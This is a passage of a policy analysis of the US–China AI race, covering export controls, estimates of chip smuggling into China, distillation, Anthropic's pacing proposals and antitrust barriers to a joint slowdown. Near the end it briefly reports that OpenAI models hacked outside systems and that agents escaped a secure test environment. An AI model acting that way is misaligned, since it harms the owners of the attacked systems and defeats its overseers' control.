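The most important assumption is that making AI safer slows its development. If customers will only buy systems that are safe as well as capable, as they might with self-driving cars, θ is low or even negative and competition need not reduce safety. A developer could also take compute for safety from its customers instead of from its research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new ability, though customers would get 11.5% less service during that period. Most race models leave out this option, so they probably overstate how much a developer must slow down to be safer. But a developer that needs the lost revenue to buy its next chips may still be slowed down.

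The models' results also depend on the assumption that coming first is much better than coming second. If *B* were higher than *A* in the RAND model, nobody would hurry to be first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can instead make companies wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a short lead could be decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt it, also disagree about how much coming first matters.

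Abraham and colleagues' pessimistic result, that a country should race if its rival does, depends on assuming that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose a second racer added another 5 to the harm in the version with *B* at 80. A country facing a racing rival would then get 81 by being careful and 80 by racing, so it should be careful whatever its rival did. With *B* at 40, it would get 60 by racing and 53 by being careful, so it should still race. They list this assumption among the model's limitations, and it seems doubtful for AI, since two hurried projects can go wrong in more ways than a single project can.

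All the arguments for restraint assume that governments see the danger. A country that thinks *c* is 1 will race in both RAND examples, even if the true figure is 50. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about their own model, where a pause becomes stable only when countries believe that losing control would be bad enough. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which is unlikely. If only one country is worried, the other will still race, however careful the first one is.

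Finally, spending more on safety only partly makes up for racing. In Gan's model of competing companies, forcing each of them to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on research lowers it to 4%. Safety knowledge takes time to build up, and companies that race leave little time for it. Gan objects to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, for the same reason. It commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves them free to develop AI as fast as they like.

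## Do the controls hold China back?

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and its leading chip designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones that the public can use. Supporters of the controls tend to cite the gap in chips, while critics point to how close the models are. Nobody has a complete count of the chips China uses, because smugglers hide what they ship and cloud companies do not publish who rents from them.

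### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates countries' shares of AI compute in two ways. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and China's own chip production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also added up the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to Chinese customers, and concluded that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that their share was falling.

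Smuggling probably explains much of the difference. By the end of 2025, China had made or legally bought roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in another 660,000. That makes about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's 20 million, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI alone.

Analysts also count data centres one by one, but this works badly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest. The sites that outsiders can study are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre,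 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents in total processing performance, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's partly because of how they are made. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slow and makes defects more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

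SMIC could still make a great many of these processors. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in September 2025 that it could produce tens of millions a year if it made nothing else. Huawei's tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory that Huawei can get:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
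| Foreign HBM left from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is about 200 times as large. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to cut Nvidia's lead in HBM to 11 times by 2028, but better Nvidia chips would raise its lead in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei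 smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models than for training them. If the Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that it depends on the same SMIC factories and scarce memory as Huawei.

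All these figures come from a model whose inputs are estimates of factory output. But Huawei would still be far behind even if Epoch AI were wrong by a factor of three.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the same quantity from both ends of the trade:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, and allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The median result is 530,000.
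- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, then adds something for buyers who bypass dealers. The median result is 700,000.

Combining the two gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the allegations. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

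Other estimates look similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method to estimate dealers' sales.

Procurement and trade records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched half a year of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the documents named, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

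### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. Writing for the firm in December 2026, Nanos and colleagues repeated its claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.2 million H100s, not counting cooling. They say they consistently find far fewer AI chips in data centres outside China than factories have shipped.

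Much of their public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The main reason is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a Taiwanese company sells a server to a buyer in Malaysia, who sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

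The mismatch shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, which is legal if they are ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues concede that the customs category includes ordinary servers and that trade statistics never match perfectly. They use price to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI hardware costs that much.

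A high price is good evidence that a server contains AI chips, but Nvidia may have sold some of those chips to China under licence. Its licensed sales there came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter alone. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. Licensed H200s could also appear as re-exports from the United States, since the licence terms require testing in an American laboratory.

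The public figures also account for far less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so 27,500 of them would need about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or from data that SemiAnalysis has not published. SemiAnalysis sells such data and advertises it in the article, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a striking number that outsiders cannot check.

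Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but legal sales of Malaysian-made servers through a third country could explain some of it. Shipments into Malaysia are weaker evidence of smuggling. Taiwan's computer exports there rose more than fourfold in the year to March 2025, but Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia might be building data centres and that buyers were hurrying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule.

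The 1.5-gigawatt figure may well be right, since 1.2 million H100s would fall within Epoch AI's range even for the end of 2025. But the published evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips much better than one above a million.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Bloomberg found that this included at least 136,000 chips, Epoch AI reports, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Investigators have not shown where the other 50,000 went.

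The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology of the investigation into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. Megaspeed still went on to import $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Ganguly's *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (2026) reports that corporate records also connect the company to past Chinese state investment.

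*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List only in November 2026. By then the investigation had lasted about two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia had long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, but its CEO, Jensen Huang, gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He added that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still insisted Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. His testimony settles whether smuggling happens, but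 he gave no figure for how much.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can avoid the risks of smuggling by using chips in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home (cited in Fortune, 2025). At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

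Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) notes that providers do not publish the amount and that American rules do not limit how much each customer can rent. The figures for China's share of compute and for smuggling exclude rented chips. If Chinese companies rented 5% of the world's AI compute, or a million H100-equivalents, they would have about 50% more than the estimates show. The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce the amount, but it is too recent to have had much effect.

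### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) from benchmark scores collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity, by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the average American lead at six to nine months (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

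These gaps look too small for a country with a seventh of America's compute, but AI improves so fast that a large difference in compute amounts to a short delay. Training compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms make the same compute go about six times further every year. Together that is roughly 26-fold annual growth. Suppose a developer knows all the leader's methods but always has 7.2 times less compute, the ratio between the American and Chinese shares. It will match the leader's present position once 26-fold growth has made up the 7.2:

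ln 7.2 ÷ ln 26 = 0.61 years, or about seven months

If algorithms kept improving but training runs stopped growing, the delay would be about 13 months. The seven-month estimate fits the measured gaps better than it should, since national totals are a poor guide to what any one laboratory has. Still, the calculation shows that a gap of a few months is about what one should expect even if chips still matter.

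A laboratory also needs only a small part of its country's chips for one training run. About 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, more than most of 2026's Claude models needed, and China has over 60 times as many. China has a much greater shortage of chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but because that progress depends on experiments, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. China also lacks chips for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although low prices may explain part of the gap.

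RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It argued that America's advantage was its total computing capacity, which affects how widely a country can use AI.

**Training on rivals' outputs.** Chinese developers can save compute by learning from American models, a technique called distillation. They send an American model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. The American company has already paid for the research and failed experiments behind those answers. Chhabra says virtually all of China's leading laboratories distill American models, and that Anthropic closes millions of accounts involved in it each week. He thinks the American lead would be 12 to 18 months without distillation.

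If Chhabra is right, distillation has halved the lead, and chip controls can do little to stop it because the copying happens through ordinary accounts. But he didn't explain how he arrived at 12 to 18 months, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because a developer can copy only what others have already built and made available.

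Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese developers may have private models too. If those are closer in capability to their public models, the real American lead is longer than three months, and it would grow whenever an American company delayed a release for safety.

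### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics think the controls have given Huawei what it most needed, a large group of customers who cannot buy from Nvidia. In April 2026 Huang compared the policy to earlier ones that he blames for driving American telecommunications companies out of most of the world, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026). Nvidia's H20 sales also fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold no H20s in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The same article reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American restrictions.

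Some evidence for this view comes from software. Chinese developers have found Huawei's chips hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. But software improves when demanding customers use it, and the controls push those customers toward Chinese chips.

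Chinese chipmakers seem to be making progress. Their chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a delivery and services company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

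The case is much weaker for hardware. Controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese substitutes, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit the supply of those substitutes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, so sales of American chips would take little business from it. Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.

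Critics have been too pessimistic about the controls before. After Huawei and SMIC produced a 7-nanometre chip, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (September 2023) that the controls were clearly failing. Three years later, SMIC's best process still belongs to that generation. From a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, Epoch AI's analysts found that it contained TSMC processors and Korean memory, so even China's substitute depended on foreign factories.

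The cost to American firms depends on whether they can sell the same chips elsewhere. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and could not easily sell it to anyone else. In 2026, however, factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, according to CNAS (2026). The Institute for Progress calculates that each H200 made for China uses factory capacity that could have produced 1.7 times as much processing performance in B200s. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia loses little revenue by not selling to China. Huang's worry about the long run still applies, because developers who have learned Huawei's software may not return to Nvidia's.

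### China without the controls

Chip prices give some idea of how much the controls restrict China. Smuggled chips have sold there for around one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese companies also paid almost $18 billion for H20s before the April 2025 ban, according to Epoch AI's figures, and got the computing speed of only 220,000 H100s. They therefore paid about $82,000 for the speed of one H100, which itself cost about $25,000. The H20's fast memory added value that this comparison leaves out, but few companies would have bought it if they could have bought the H100.

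Chinese buyers had also reportedly asked for more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so filling those orders would have more than doubled China's AI compute. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a sale of three million in 2026, and estimates that China could not produce as much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies may order more than they expect to receive, and Beijing might have blocked many of the purchases, but orders on that scale are hard to explain unless Chinese developers are short of chips.

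The effect on Chinese models is much less certain. On the rough calculation above, doubling China's compute would move its developers ahead by about two and a half months (ln 2 ÷ ln 26 = 0.21 years), nearly all of the gap that Raschka measured. But with more chips, those developers might have put less effort into efficient algorithms, and might have used the extra chips to serve customers instead of training better models. In January 2026 Chinese technology leaders played down the chances of overtaking the United States, citing the shortage of compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

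## Is a lead used to make AI safer?

People who want America to stay ahead, alone or with allies, often promise that the leader can slow down near the most dangerous stage and use its lead to work on safety. Until 2026 there was little evidence to test this promise. That year, Anthropic offered to slow down, its main competitors said they agreed, and the US government had to say what it thought the American lead was for.

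### Two versions of the promise

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it if necessary, for example by putting extra work into alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) while AI was rapidly improving itself. A country two years ahead could spend six months on this work and still be 18 months ahead. A country two months ahead would have almost no time to spare, so he wants to build up the lead first.

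In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues for slowing AI development now and says the United States could do this without losing its lead. He believes that if developers spent even an extra year or two on alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers would have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers could now use the extra time to study the problem directly.

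Amodei's plan protects the lead in two ways. Companies in democracies would slow down together, so none would lose its place to another, and China would not get the chips to catch up in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In January, Amodei had argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

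This plan depends heavily on the chip controls, because a country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as it is ahead. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and works at half speed while China continues at full speed. After a year, the United States has made six months of progress and China has made twelve, so the United States has gained six months but used up its whole lead. Stopping completely for six months would have the same result.

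The American lead is about three months by Raschka's measure of public models and six to nine months by Chhabra's estimate. Neither is enough for Amodei's year or two unless China also slows down, by agreement or for lack of chips. If American models improved more slowly, China might slow down a little too, because its developers would have less to copy through distillation.

Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, accepts that condition in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He argues that if the United States is thinking of pacing AI, it must also get serious about making sure China restrains itself. Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's much gloomier estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American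 lead, and so would probably require an international deal. It criticises Amodei for implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has taken several steps on its own. In September it promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models, and by November it had begun working with them. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which presumably costs it revenue.

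The other two steps concern speed. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and perhaps a much longer one later.

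### Why six weeks comes to two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. Its median estimate for the pretraining delay is only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group models AI development as a loop. Researchers use compute and existing AI to find better methods, and those methods produce more capable AI, which speeds up the research. Anthropic's delay barely interrupts this loop because its other research continues. The training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in November and December, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

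A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would make research 6% faster, work that takes 42 days without it would take 42 ÷ 1.06, or 39.6 days, with it, so a 42-day delay sets research back by 2.4 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by 21 days, so a pause of this kind is worth more once AI does most of the research.

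A waiting period slows the loop more directly, by delaying each new model's use in research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
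|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The losses add up because each new model brings another wait. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two".

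Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates are also medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They may overstate what Anthropic can do alone, because a competitor that does not wait could reach these milestones first.

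Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. He now thinks the proposal is closer to slowing to 85, and he wants the driver to stop. Even if AI takes six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to become that dangerous, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

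Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and Lifland agrees that it is useful practice. The forecasts also leave out part of the benefit, because they measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic might use six weeks to make its next model safer even if dangerous AI arrived no later. Outsiders can't judge whether it did until they see how the company used the time.

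### How Washington answered

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's proposal within days, but Donald Trump did not. On 13 September he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted it to stay ahead, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

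David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. He thinks developers should face product liability, the threat of being sued for harm, instead of a system of government approval (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described how competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sacks's answer is reasonable for a company that wants a favour, but it does not help with that problem. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay.

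On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, adding that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). This is close to the reverse of Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead makes it safe to slow down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that the administration sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation to keep America dominant. If the government sees a reason to press on whether it is ahead or behind, it will never use its lead to slow down.

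Later that day the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility. The government thus endorsed a voluntary version of something like the first step of Amodei's plan, but did not support the second, a common limit on speed.

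### Why companies cannot simply agree

Amodei's second step also has a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like such an agreement. He therefore asked the government for a waiver to let companies discuss a slowdown. The administration dismissed the industry's request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggesting that it suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition.

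On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies largely made the alleged agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

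Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. It is doubtful that these statements amount to an agreement. Executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and the companies could argue that each decided independently.

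The plaintiffs object to private agreements that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control its safety through such deals, so the suit does not defend unlimited speed.

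A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Companies can still share some safety research or adopt common standards, but a pact to limit how fast they improve their models is much harder to defend.

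Competition law therefore discourages companies from slowing down together, even though each would lose less that way than by slowing down alone, which the law allows. Legislation could solve this, because companies that slow down to comply with a law have not made a deal with one another. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods. But Garekar reports that Congress is divided over AI and has done little to regulate it.

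The suspicion of self-interest has some basis, because a joint slowdown could preserve the current ranking of companies, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should regulate itself. This supports having a public body set the pace, and Amodei's proposed law goes some way towards that.

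### The race as an argument against safety rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri says the promise of safety through leadership does harm long before any country has a lead it could use to make AI safer. He criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and that winning will make it secure. Each country, he argues, drops its rules for fear of the other, and both end up less safe.

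He disputes three claims behind this belief. The first is that deregulation can produce a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation. He replies that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The third is that less oversight makes a country more secure. He argues that it could instead make disinformation, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

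People have repeatedly cited the race as a reason to limit AI regulation. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and replaced it with one on removing barriers to American leadership. In March OpenAI asked the government to shield AI companies from burdensome state laws, which it said could benefit China. Later that spring Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said the country needed this to beat China. After that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court so that American companies could win.

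But lawmakers often reject this argument. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, passed a law in September 2025 that requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government and label AI-generated content, yet its developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

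Fear of China can also lead to more regulation. The chip controls burden Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, and the June 2026 order against foreign users burdened Anthropic. But these rules restrict who may use American technology and do little to restrict what American companies build. Amodei is unusual in using the rivalry to argue for both kinds of rule.

Abiri has better evidence that companies and politicians cite the race to oppose safety rules than that the race is why those rules fail. Many industries without a Chinese rival also resist regulation. His point about shrinking leads is stronger, and it weakens the case for using a lead to make AI safer as much as the case for continuing to race. If a lead disappears within months, a government that gives up safety rules to get it may no longer have it by the time it decides to be careful.

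### What a lead has bought so far

A company can use its lead to influence competitors as well as to gain time. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says other companies copy its safety practices, partly because they want to hire the same people, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, made on the day of the first essay, is some evidence of this influence. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

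OpenAI's other conduct is less encouraging. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Pausing after an accident is sensible, but Aschenbrenner's idea was to use a lead to prevent accidents.

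Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its delay, Parekh notes. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but it fits the modelling. Investors had little reason to punish a delay that would set the company back only a few days.

The national lead is harder to use for safety, because if Anthropic slows down, OpenAI and Google can keep the United States just as far ahead of China as before. All the leading American developers would have to slow down, and the government would have to order them to or allow them to agree to it. So far it has done neither. Lifland wants the government to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China insisted on racing anyway, his plan would have American developers resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The plan would deliberately use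 the American lead over China to slow down, which the United States has not yet done.

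## Will allies coordinate, and can they rely on Washington?

A coalition of democracies works only if allies give up sales to China when Washington asks, and can count on American technology in return. Allies have restricted exports alongside the United States since the start of the Cold War, though usually late and under pressure. Washington's reliability became much more doubtful in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models for every customer worldwide.

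### CoCom and the price of agreement

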